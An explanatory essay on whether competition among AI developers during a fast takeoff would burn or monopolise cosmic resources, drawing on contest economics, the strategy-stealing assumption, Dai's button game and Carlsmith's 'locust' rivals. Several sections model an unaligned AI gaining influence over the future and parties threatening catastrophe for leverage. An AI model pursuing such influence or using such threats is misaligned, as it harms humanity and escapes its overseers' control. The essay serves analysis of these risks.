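# Would competition during a fast AI takeoff leave significant resources for the rest of humanity?

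## The question, the argument and the terms

Several companies, with powerful states behind them, are trying to build AI systems that do nearly all intellectual work better than people do. Some researchers expect a fast takeoff, a period of months or a few years in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly greater ability and economic power. If several developers entered this period at about the same level, they would compete for markets, and the winners might also gain the first claim on energy and raw materials beyond the Earth. The rest of humanity, meaning everyone who does not own or control a leading AI developer or the state behind it, might get very little.

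Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes slow from fast takeoff by how quickly world output doubles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites his definition. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if no such interval comes before the one-year doubling. For comparison, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double.

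According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, research effort worldwide now rises by less than 5% a year, but the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once the AI total rivals the human total, the combined total will grow much faster than it does now. They therefore think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. An "industrial explosion" could follow, in which robots build factories that build more robots without needing human workers, and output doubles every few years or even every few months. They decline to estimate the peak growth rate.

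Growth on that scale soon exceeds what Earth can supply. The same authors estimate that humanity's energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. It would therefore match all of that sunlight after thirteen or fourteen doublings, which would take less than fifteen years at one doubling a year. The next large supply is the sunlight that misses Earth, which is nearly all of the Sun's output, followed by the energy of other stars. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is limited by the speed of light and the expansion of the universe.

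MacAskill and Moorhouse count "races to grab offworld resources" among the main hazards of a fast takeoff. A country or company with a temporary lead in AI could put up solar farms in a commons such as the high seas or space, and rivals would find its physical presence hard to challenge even where the law was unclear. If the growth rate itself rises over time, a small early lead also widens in proportion. So a few months' lead in software might become a lead in industry, and then a first claim on most unclaimed resources.

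### Constant-sum games, negative-sum games and races to the bottom

In a constant-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Negative-sum competition leaves the competitors with less in total than they could have had by agreeing not to compete.

Two grocers on one street have customers who spend 1,000 a week in total. Each grocer takes 500 and closes on Sundays. As long as they only draw customers from each other, the game is constant-sum. If one opens on Sundays, paying 50 in wages and drawing 100 in trade from the other, it has 550 left and the other has 400. The other grocer does better by opening too, which leaves each with 450. The customers still spend 1,000, split equally between the grocers, but 100 of it now goes to Sunday wages.

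The grocers have also lost their day of rest, which both valued. That loss is the result of a race to the bottom, in which each competitor gives up something it values because its rivals do. The grocers could have wasted the same 100 on advertising and still closed on Sundays, so a negative-sum contest need not be a race to the bottom. The two often occur together, though, and they are worst when giving something up also harms bystanders. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) attributes rival states' rush to deploy untested technology to this mixture of competition and harm to others.

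### Three different losses

In a simple example, all reachable resources total 100 units, and under some agreement the racers would hold 50 and the rest of humanity 50. The even split is arbitrary. Competition could ruin that outcome in three ways, and each can happen without the other two.

| What happens | Burned in competing | Destroyed | Racers hold | Rest of humanity holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
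| Agreement, no race | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Costly race, shares unchanged | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Cheap race, winners take nearly everything | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Careless race that ends in catastrophe | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The remedies differ. When the winners take 99 units, all 100 still exist, so a tax could redistribute some of them, or the winners could choose to share. No transfer can recover the 60 units that the racers used up. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything means an average loss of 10 units, which is less than the loss from the race, but if the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to try again.

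An outcome that wastes fewer resources can let one party keep more of them. A quick and complete victory may use up little, because the winner can stop spending once it has no rivals left to outspend, but it also leaves the winner free to keep everything. Closely matched rivals may each be too weak to take everything, but may use up a great deal trying. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on worlds with several very powerful AI systems, describes a bad case of this kind. Even if many of the systems are aligned with human interests, they could fall into long, ineffectual warfare, with humanity as a "civilian casualty".

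### The argument in steps

The pessimistic argument has six premises and a conclusion. Different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. **Several actors race.** Two or more developers or states come close to very capable AI at about the same time, and each would sooner pay high costs or run risks than come second. The record of what AI developers and governments have done under competition is the main evidence.
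2. **The takeoff is fast and reaches far.** It puts resources on a cosmic scale within the racers' grasp before others can catch up. Growth estimates bear on this.
3. **Nobody settles the shares beforehand.** No authority assigns the resources, and the racers fail to reach an agreement that they can enforce. Here the evidence comes from game theory, from past races and from experiments in which people or AI agents share a resource.
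4. **Extra effort buys a larger share.** A racer that spends more, moves faster or drops a precaution gains at its rivals' expense. Economists have modelled such contests in general. For space in particular it is a question of physics, because extra energy has to buy a real head start.
5. **The racers therefore burn much of the prize or run a serious risk of destroying it.** Contest models and experiments give estimates of the burning. Models of AI races deal with the risk; in one of them, *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), rivals loosen safety limits even though they value winning much less than they fear being wiped out.
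6. **The winners keep nearly all of what remains.** This turns on how much the leaders could take, what leaving a share would cost them and what they want.
7. **So little is left for everyone else.**

Burning and taking are separate routes to the conclusion, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything, *b* the fraction that the racers burn if there is none, and *s* the share of the remainder that goes to the rest of humanity. If the three do not affect one another, the rest of humanity can expect the fraction

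(1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*) × *s*

of the whole. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, half the prize burned and a 1% share, that comes to 0.45 units out of 100. Ending the burning altogether would only double the figure. Raising the share from 1% to 10% would multiply it by ten. Burning matters most in this sum when it comes close to total, and a contest that wastes half of everything, dreadful as that sounds, does less to the outsiders' portion than a stingy winner does. For anyone who cares about the total, whoever holds it, half of everything is still gone.

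People who think about the very long run have most closely studied the premise that nobody settles the shares. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Three conditions could each prevent it in principle: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defenders, which would let each community ignore pressure from its neighbours. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could escape such a future without at least one of them. On that view, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the probability that all three fail to appear. If each condition has a 60% chance of appearing given that the ones before it have failed, that minimum is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. For it to fall below 1%, each condition would need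 a chance of nearly 80%.

That figure is not an estimate of how likely the rest of humanity is to end up with little, because people could be rich in a world that nobody chose. A world government might completely stop competitors from wasting resources on the race and then keep everything for its own leaders. Ending the waste can therefore leave the amount taken from everyone else unchanged, or increase it.

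Some people also claim that negative-sum competition speeds races to the bottom. The most likely mechanism is a loss of slack. Competitors with resources to spare can use them on things that do not help them win, such as safety work, leisure or generosity, but the more they use up in competing, the less they have left for these things. Assadi makes the related point that people today live far above subsistence and can spend the surplus on what they value, while future people struggling to survive might have less chance to. Negative-sum competition could also slow these races, since rivals who see the waste mounting have a growing reason to agree to stop.

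### A significant share or a significant amount

In *Space races*, Sandberg addresses the physical side of the question, asking whether it is rational to use up much of what is available on expansion, or whether even very aggressive settlers would "leave significant resources behind for consumption". "Significant" can mean a large share of the whole or a large absolute amount. The difference matters in space, where a share many orders of magnitude smaller than the whole can still be a very large amount.

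Suppose the racers kept everything except one billionth of the Sun's output. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so about 4 × 10¹⁷ watts would be left over. That is roughly twice the sunlight that falls on the Earth, which intercepts a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight falling on the Earth, so the leftover would be some 20,000 times what humanity uses now, or about 50 megawatts for each of eight billion people. Even if only a tenth of it became useful work, the efficiency they assume for solar farms in space, the result would be around 2,000 times present use.

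As a share, it is nothing. As an amount, it would support a standard of living that nobody has ever had.

Whether the amount or the share matters depends on what the resources are for. A fixed number of people can use only so much comfort, so their material welfare depends on the amount. On that measure the pessimistic conclusion is very hard to reach, because the winners would have to leave less than a billionth of one star. Influence depends on the share. A community with a billionth of the energy has roughly a billionth of the bargaining power, and it may keep even that only as long as the owners of the rest allow it. For people who think that value grows in proportion to resources, because twice the energy could support twice as many good lives, every increase in the share matters. Two people can therefore agree on the facts of a race and still disagree about whether it left significant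 resources.

### Where the idea comes from

The worry predates the current AI race. It began with Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which tried to explain why astronomers see so many stars that nobody appears to be using. Hanson, an economist, assumed that no one can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each goes to whoever arrives first. He concluded that settlers at the frontier would come to value little besides staying there. He compared their expansion to a "wildfire" that turns the easy kindling to ash while "leaving slow-burning trunks mostly untouched". The original model therefore leaves a good deal unused, namely whatever cannot support rapid growth. Hanson left property rights and coordination among colonies for later work. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made coordination central, arguing that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends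 on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a 2004 paper on evolution and the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, shifted attention from the resources competitors use up to how competition changes the competitors themselves. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it does not help them compete, so an enormous economy could contain nobody able to enjoy anything. Also in 2014, the blogger Scott Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", which collected everyday and historical examples of competitive traps, from arms races to overfarmed lakes, and named them after a god who demands sacrifice. Much informal discussion of races to the bottom in AI circles draws on that essay.

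Assadi lists Hanson's 1998 paper, both of Bostrom's works and Alexander's essay among the relatively few works that consider evolutionary futures at length. Assadi also adds a historical example, the spread of farming. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory. But early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though most people would probably not have chosen this.

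Selection would have hardly any time to work in a takeoff that lasts a few years and involves a handful of developers and states. Farming spread over many generations, as groups that did not adopt it shrank or moved away. Hanson's settlers also come to resemble one another over a great many launches, because the slower ones fall behind. In a fast takeoff, the racers would instead have to knowingly waste the resources they are competing for, because each expects the others to do so. A small group that can foresee the waste is also in a better position to negotiate than farmers were over ten thousand years, if it has the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that human deliberation would not speed up along with the technology. At ten times the pace of history, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

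## The argument that good values can keep their share, and where it fails

A group that enters a fast takeoff with most of the world's resources has reason to expect to keep most of them, because it can copy whatever its rivals do to gain influence. Christiano set out this reasoning in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He was considering a contest between people and an unaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs, but the reasoning applies equally to developers, states and the public. If it is right, racing alone cannot give the racers nearly everything unless they started with nearly everything.

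The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has one that would gain them about as much. Their influence must also be flexible, so that they can decide later how to use it. Unlike an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, humanity does not yet know what to use its resources for, and may need a long time to work it out.

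The name comes from a proof about board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a sure way to win. If they did, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both players would be sure to win, which is impossible. The proof requires only that the strategy is available to the first player, not that they see a rival use it first. So a gunfighter who learns too late that the winning strategy was to shoot first isn't a counterexample, because both gunfighters could have done it. A small group that secretly prepares a surprise attack is a harder case, because to match its strategy, everyone else would have to strike first at an enemy they may not know exists.

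### The symmetry argument

In Christiano's main example, an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He asks whether people can expect to end up with 99% of the universe. The argument that they can rests on a theorem that Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*.

In Taylor's games, each player picks an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows beforehand. The game is symmetric, so if the players swap actions, they swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy gives the probability of each choice.

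Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. A coalition that contains at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players and knows the policies of the others can secure an expected share of at least (*k* − 1)/*k*, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With 100 equal players, one of them the unaligned AI, *k* is 100 and the proof is as follows.

1. The AI has some policy, which may involve chance.
2. The other 99 players each adopt that policy and act on it independently.
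3. All 100 players now behave alike, so by symmetry each expects the same share, *s*.
4. The shares add up to 1, so 100*s* = 1 and *s* = 1/100.
5. The 99 players together expect 99/100.

They do not need to coordinate better than the AI does, since each acts alone.

The fourth step depends on the constant sum. Without it, the 99 players still get 99% of the total, but the total may shrink. Suppose a single aggressor can raise its holding from 1 unit to 5, leaving 95 for the others, but the total falls from 100 units to 50 if everyone is aggressive. If the majority copies the aggressor, it keeps its 99% share but has only 49.5 units. If it holds back, it has 95 units and the aggressor's share rises to 5%. A majority that cares about the amount will therefore hold back, even though it could copy the aggressor.

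Even in a constant-sum game, a majority cannot always guarantee itself a share proportional to its size. Suppose five players each choose red or blue. Everyone with the more common colour pays 1, and the players with the less common colour split the money. Two players who agree to choose different colours will beat the other three. If those three choose blue, blue and red, the three blues pay 3 in total and the two reds collect 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the trio loses 0.5. If all three choose the same colour, they lose 3 in total. When the payoffs are rescaled to add up to 1, three-fifths of the players can secure only half of the prize. Taylor's theorem guarantees them exactly this share, because three-fifths lies between 1/2 and 2/3.

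Taylor also describes a game in which minorities fare much worse. The players pick from a list of options, and those who made the most popular choice split the prize. A majority can secretly agree on an option chosen at random, which will then always be the most popular. With 1,000 options, everyone else together can expect at most a thousandth of the prize, even if they are 49% of the players.

This matters for the rest of humanity because the players in these games represent units of power, not people. The theorem guarantees outsiders nothing, however many there are, if they enter the takeoff with only 40% of whatever decides the contest, such as computing power, weapons and money.

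Christiano thinks that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to plan around. Most ways of gaining influence involve gathering resources, and an aligned AI can gather them exactly as an unaligned one would. The only difference is who ends up with them. He also thinks the total is nearly fixed, because most of the resources are around distant stars and human decisions change when we settle them by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. Taylor is more cautious about whether one agent can copy another's strategy. What works for an agent depends on where it is and what it has, so it would have to adapt a rival's plan to its own circumstances, and Taylor does not find it obvious how.

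Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. He puts the alignment problem first. If developers can build powerful AI but cannot choose its goals, building one helps only those who share the goals it ends up with. The assumption could also fail because people care about things other than long-run influence. If an AI with 1% of resources spends everything on long-run influence and people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI's share rises from 1% to about 9% (1 unit against 9.9). Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly offset by taxing savers. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, found that answer too glib, since even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The same arithmetic applies to a developer that reinvests all its profits while the public spends most of its income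 on living.

### When a contest ends in surrender and when in a race

Two of the eleven failures, threats and recklessness, depend mainly on competitors being able to destroy the prize. Dai's button game is a very simple model of both. At most one of two players, A and B, can win, and the winner gets 3. A gets 2 if B wins, but B gets 0 if A wins. If neither wins, both get 0, so B does as badly when A wins as when both lose.

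Player A moves first and holds a button. Pressing it ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both players lose. A can instead surrender, which gives player B the win, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, and pressing gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

B decides last. It expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing and nothing from surrendering, so it will press if it gets the button. A foresees this, so it expects 1.8 from pressing, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 2 from surrendering. A therefore surrenders, and nobody runs any risk.

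If A's payoff from B's victory is 1.5 instead of 2, pressing still gives A 1.8, but passing gives only 0.9 and surrendering 1.5. So A presses, which leaves B with an expected payoff of 0 and carries a 40% chance that both players lose everything. A coin toss would have given A an expected payoff of 2.25 and B 1.5, so both would have agreed to one if B could have bound itself not to press. The contest has become negative-sum in the full sense only because A minds losing more.

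Two further cases, in the first and last rows below, show what happens when the players care equally about each other's victory.

| A's payoff if B wins | B's payoff if A wins | What happens | Chance that both lose | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Both pass and a coin decides | 0% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | A surrenders | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | A presses | 40% | 1.8 | 0 |
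| 0 | 0 | A presses | 40% | 1.8 | 0 |

When B is ready to press, A gives way only if B's victory is worth more to A than a 60% chance of winning itself. A safer button makes A less willing to give way. If pressing worked 90% of the time, A would give way only if B's victory were worth more to it than a 90% chance of winning, so there would be more races, though each would be less deadly. If pressing worked less than half of the time, B would prefer the coin and nobody would press.

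The winner's expected generosity therefore affects whether A races. A believable promise by B to share with the loser could raise what A gets by surrendering from 1.5 to above 1.8, and A would then surrender instead of racing. This promise would help the rest of humanity even if it covered only the losing developer, because outsiders have no button to press but still bear the 40% risk. Real developers do not know each other's payoffs or the odds of ruin this precisely, and if A underestimates the danger, it will press when it should have surrendered.

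### Threats that only one side can make

A surrenders even though it is no weaker than B, since it moves first and has the same button. If B also got 2 from its rival's victory, both would pass and A would expect 2.5. Because B is indifferent to its rival's victory, A gets half a point less and B gets the whole prize.

A cannot copy this advantage, which B has only because it does not care whether the contest ends in ruin or in A's victory. A might pretend not to care either, or have a machine press its button automatically. But a bluff can fail, and if both sides install such machines, they get the disaster A wanted to avoid.

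Christiano describes the same problem with very unequal sides. Agents with one set of values hold 99% of the world, agents with another set hold 1%, and the smaller group threatens to destroy everything unless the two split it evenly. Such threats favor the smaller group because it has less to lose and more to gain. Suppose it will carry out the threat if the larger group refuses. It risks its 1% of the world to gain another 49%, so the threat is worth making if the chance of success is above 2%. If the larger group made the same threat to take the remaining 1%, it would risk 99% to gain 1% and would need a chance of success above 99%.

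Small groups also have less reason to spend resources on safety. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reply to Christiano's essay, points out that small groups benefit from larger groups' efforts to prevent extinction whether or not they contribute. If all groups together hold 100 units of resources, a precaution that uses 0.5 units and lowers the chance of losing everything by one percentage point saves 1 unit on average. A group with 99% of the resources gets 0.99 units of that benefit and should take the precaution, but a group with 1% gets only 0.01 and does better to spend the 0.5 on growth.

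Christiano was not very worried about recklessness because he thought causing extinction on purpose was much easier than causing it by accident, though he added that technology could change this. He was less sure about threats and could imagine them being "a big deal".

Easy negotiation would remove the waste, since the parties could always agree to avoid ruin, but it would not restore the shares that cautious parties lose. In the first version of Dai's game, nobody takes a risk and no agreement could make one player better off without hurting the other, yet the cautious player still does worse than it would against an equally cautious rival. A peaceful takeoff is therefore weak evidence that its terms were fair, because the most reckless party may have got its way without doing anything reckless.

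### Is the future nearly constant-sum?

Defenders of the assumption reply that Dai's game leaves out what would happen once developers had solved alignment. People who care mostly about the very long run would then be dividing a nearly fixed stock of stars and galaxies, with only a few notable exceptions. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If anyone could trigger it, the owner of a single star could threaten every other owner.

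Dai thinks the exceptions are much larger. Competitors might burn resources to claim more territory, as in a second toy game about two galaxies, though whether that would work in space depends on the physics of fast probes. War could destroy some of the resources, and the possibility of war makes threats useful even if nobody fights. Value might also rise more than proportionally with resources. For example, the entropy that a black hole can absorb rises with the square of its mass. If that capacity is what matters, two owners who each build a black hole from half of the matter get a quarter of theolriginal capacity each, so dividing the matter loses half of the total.

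The defenders also say that few people take the assumption as true without argument. Instead, people use it to look for exceptions. They start from the idea that each group keeps its share, then ask what would stop that from happening and how much it would matter. Most of Christiano's eleven failures would remain even if the total were perfectly fixed, because they come from differences in what the parties want, how well they cooperate and how easily others can manipulate them.

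The argument that good values can keep their share is useful for finding problems, but it is a weak forecast for the rest of humanity because it needs three conditions to hold at once. Developers must have solved alignment, the public must start with most of the relevant power, and no party can be able to gain by threatening catastrophe. A race makes it less likely that developers will solve alignment, and it may determine whether the public holds most of the power before most people have noticed.

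### Rivals who want to burn resources

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive competition in the long run. He assumes that AI will outdo people at nearly all work, but separates the labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard do not have to be good fighters themselves, and AI systems could likewise do the work while human values set its aims. Carlsmith asks whether those values could still lose, even if developers had solved alignment.

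Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of losing, and complains that Alexander's essay on Moloch does not separate them well enough. One is a negative-sum contest, such as an arms race. The parties can prevent this by coordinating, because they all foresee the waste and want to avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this is hard in practice, but he hopes that better technology will make commitments more reliable, and he is optimistic that coordination will prevent many such contests.

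The other is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, where one party's values give it an edge. Carlsmith's main example is a rival with locust-like values, which prizes fast growth and consumption for their own sake. Suppose two equal rivals could either hold 50 units each or race, burning 60 between them and finishing with 20 each. An AI that wants to make paperclips loses 30 units' worth of paperclips by racing, so it has a strong reason to sign a treaty. A locust-like rival regards the 30 units it burned as well used, so it loses nothing by racing and gains from any extra territory. Carlsmith imagines it burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1% faster, which no paperclip maker would do.

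A treaty cannot remove this waste, because one side does not consider it waste. If the locusts like building weapons, everyone else has to match them or risk invasion.

Carlsmith concedes that the locust example is a little unfair, because it supposes that somebody wants the very behaviour others would negotiate to avoid. Greedy rivals are much more common than locusts, and they can be bought off. Because selection has so little time to work in a fast takeoff, locust-like values would at first mostly have to come from how somebody trained an AI. Over longer periods Carlsmith expects a steady pull towards such values, because agents that come to value power for itself may gain an edge over agents that want it for something else. Partial locusts would then appear long before full ones.

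More ordinary differences between rivals can also give one an advantage. One may be willing to lie and steal when another is not, or may rush ahead without considering whether its strategy causes suffering. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the talk, adds that a race to launch space probes could penalize whoever wants to reflect first, even if no rival has strange values.

How much damage locusts would do depends on how war in space works. If it is defence-dominant, meaning that holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing it, other civilizations can ignore the locusts and keep what they have. Greenblatt thinks this is about 80% likely, and so estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. This estimate assumes that nothing is lost if defence dominates and everything is lost otherwise. Carlsmith is surprised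 at how confident people are about space warfare, which is reasonable because nobody has ever fought a war in space. The two disagree less about policy than one might expect from Greenblatt's numbers, because Greenblatt also wants serious safeguards for as long as the question is open.

### Limiting the competition

If coordination cannot deal with such rivals, somebody has to stop them from arising or growing too strong. Carlsmith considers a ban on creating agents with locust-like values, and enforced limits on settling space, reproduction, technical progress and military power. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, at least against locusts, but he is uneasy about it and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

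The controls might fail, because whoever ran them would need great foresight and would have to watch for new competition within their own ranks as well as outside. The controls might also restrict too much. Carlsmith warns that people who call for central control tend to picture their favourite version of it, but may get a totalitarian or merely incompetent one that ends experiment and growth.

Carlsmith weighs these dangers against the possibility that a locust future might not be completely empty. Agents that fight over galaxies have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be intelligent and might be conscious. He still thinks nobody should simply let unlimited competition run, because it could plausibly end very badly. Even if the locusts were conscious, that would be little comfort to the people they displaced.

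Banning only locusts is less dangerous than limiting growth in general. If locusts are the only values that cannot coexist with others, the authorities could leave everyone else free to compete, much as democracies restrain particular market abuses without abolishing trade. But to enforce even that ban, someone would have to inspect every powerful AI and be strong enough to shut it down. During a fast takeoff, the only parties able to do so might be those leading the race.

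## How much of a prize competitors burn in fighting for it

When nobody can limit a race, the waste depends on how much each racer gains by spending a little more. Economists have studied this since the 1960s, beginning with firms that lobby for government favours. A firm's spending on lobbyists affects who gets a monopoly's profits but does not increase those profits. Economists call this a contest, and dissipation is the share of the prize's value that contestants use up in competing for it.

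### Rivals, luck and waste

The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Several players compete for a prize worth *V*. Each chooses how much to spend and cannot get the money back, win or lose. If there are *n* players and player *i* spends *x*ᵢ, its chance of winning is

*x*ᵢʳ / (*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ + … + *x*ₙʳ)

The exponent *r* measures the decisiveness of the contest. A player who spends twice as much as its only rival wins about 52% of the time if *r* is 0.1, 67% if *r* is 1, and 89% if *r* is 3. Corchón points out in his survey *The theory of contests* that the same fraction can stand for a share of the prize instead of a chance of winning all of it.

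One can derive the formula by multiplying each side's spending by a random amount of luck and letting the side with the larger result win. A higher *r* means that luck matters less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) describe this derivation in *Economics of Conflict* but knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from data on real conflicts. There is no data on a race into space, so any value of *r* for such a race is a guess.

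To find the total spending, suppose that every other player spends *y*. A player who spends *x* expects to gain

*V* × *x*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + (*n* − 1)*y*ʳ) − *x*

It will raise its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. The players are identical, so in equilibrium *x* equals *y*, and at that point an extra unit of spending adds *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*x*) to a player's expected winnings. Setting this equal to 1 gives each player's spending as *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². All *n* players together spend

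*r*(*n* − 1)/*n* × *V*

With *r* at 1, two players burn half of the prize and ten players burn 90% of it. Halving *r* halves the waste.

The formula works only while *r* is no greater than *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two players and about 1.11 for ten. Above that, players who spent what it predicts would lose money on average, and each would do better to spend nothing. For example, it implies that two players with *r* at 3 would burn 150% of the prize, and for years some economists took such figures seriously. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) showed that the players instead vary their spending at random, and that on average the total never exceeds the value of the prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) reports that any number of players will, on average, burn the whole prize once *r* reaches *n*/(*n* − 1).

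The extreme case is the all-pay auction, in which *r* is infinite. The highest bidder gets the prize and everyone pays their bid. If two people bid for a prize of 100, each picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. Against this rival, a bid of 30 wins 30% of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30. Every other bid up to 100 also breaks even. The average bid is 50, so the two bids together use up the whole prize on average, though in any one auction they might total 20 or 170.

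### Two galaxies

Dai's game about two galaxies applies Tullock's formula to space, with *r* = 1. Two players each own half of one galaxy and can burn some of their share to compete for a second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each has burned. Each burns 0.25 of a galaxy and gets half of the second, finishing with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy evenly without racing, each would have had 1. The race burns a quarter of the total resources.

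The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, each burns 0.09 of a galaxy and together they lose 45% of the total. If there are two players but *r* is only 0.1, each burns 0.025 of a galaxy and the total loss is 2.5%. So competition in this game can burn a large share of the resources, but how much depends on *r*, which nobody has measured. In space, *r* depends largely on the physics of fast probes.

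In Dai's model, each player is guaranteed a share of the prize. Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, argue that competing for a share differs from competing for a chance at the whole prize in all but the simplest settings. Suppose that the winner takes the whole second galaxy and that each player values every doubling of its holdings equally, so that being left with very little is especially bad. Each player then burns about 0.18 of a galaxy instead of 0.25, because it wants to keep something in case it loses. The total loss falls from 25% to about 18%, but the winner ends up with more than four times as much as the loser.

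The size of the prize also matters. Suppose the two players still own one galaxy between them but are now competing for 1,000 more. Under the formula, each should burn 250 galaxies, but each has only half a galaxy, so it burns all of that. Together they burn only 1 galaxy out of 1,001, and each ends up with 500.

Competitors in a single race can burn only what they already hold, unless they can borrow against the prize. On average, they also will not burn more than the prize is worth to them. If they value the prize only for its resources, the average loss is therefore at most the smaller of their holdings and the prize, which is never more than half of the two combined. The loss comes close to half only if the holdings and the prize are of similar size and the competitors burn nearly the full value of the prize. Competitors who also care about winning for its own sake may burn more than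 the prize is worth. Dickson et al. (2022), in *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests*, find the same for any contestants who value a prize well above its actual worth. The limit of half also leaves out damage to the prize itself, such as a war that destroys the galaxy the competitors are fighting over.

Racing would therefore waste most of a cosmic endowment only if it happened repeatedly, with the players using what they won in each race to compete in the next. The table shows what happens if the players compete for 99 new galaxies, one after another, and play every race like the first.

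| Players | Decisiveness (*r*) | Loss after one race | Loss after 99 races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 49.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 45% | 89% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 99% |

In the last row, the players burn one whole galaxy to gain the next, so after reaching 100 galaxies they own just one. Repeated fights waste a much smaller share of the total if each prize is much larger than the last. If every new prize were 1,000 times what the players held, they would burn everything they owned each time and still lose only about a thousandth of the total, because the latest prize would be far larger than all the earlier ones together.

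A takeoff could also involve many battles for one prize. For example, a series of increasingly capable AI models could decide who controls the industry afterwards. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two players never spend the prize's full value fighting for it if such a contest can end after a finite number of battles. If one player wins early by luck, the other has less reason to keep trying, so the leader can ease off too. If victory goes to whoever first gets a certain number of battles ahead, total spending stays below a fixed limit that is less than the value of the prize, however large the required lead is.

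Competitors burn nearly the whole prize only if they can keep reversing each other's lead. Deng and colleagues give the example of a contest in which a player must win many battles in a row, so one defeat wipes out all its progress. When the required number of wins is large, the players burn almost the whole prize. Developers who kept overtaking one another would be in a similar position. If a small lead instead grew until nobody could catch up, the losers would give up, so the race would waste less.

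### The bystander

In Dai's game, a bystander who owns nothing gets nothing, whether the two owners agree to divide the second galaxy peacefully or race for it. Each owner ends up with a whole galaxy if they agree and three-quarters of one if they race.

Owning even a little can help a lot if decisiveness (*r*) is low. Suppose a third player holds one-thousandth of a galaxy and spends it all on the contest, while the other two hold nearly half a galaxy each. With *r* at 1, the small player gets about 0.2% of the second galaxy. With *r* at 0.1, it gets about 27%, because the large players each spend twenty times as much as the small player but get only a slightly bigger share. Low decisiveness therefore benefits small owners as well as increasing the total left after the contest. But small owners benefit only if they can take part, and most of the rest of humanity can't because it has no rockets.

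### Racing to claim property

Another branch of economics studies races in which the first to arrive owns the prize. Lawyers call this the rule of first possession. In these races, people waste resources by arriving too early.

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* gives the example of farmers in the East who are considering an empty plot of land in the West. The labour and equipment for one farm earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn 10 more each year than the year before, reaching 200 in a certain year, which is the best time to move. But one farmer will move a year early, giving up 10 to secure all the later gains, so another will move a year before that, and so on. If the interest rate is 10%, the first farmer arrives ten years too early. Valued at the best moving date, the later gains are worth 1,100 and the ten years of lower earnings cost 1,100. The race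 therefore uses up the whole benefit of settling the land, though the land itself is unharmed.

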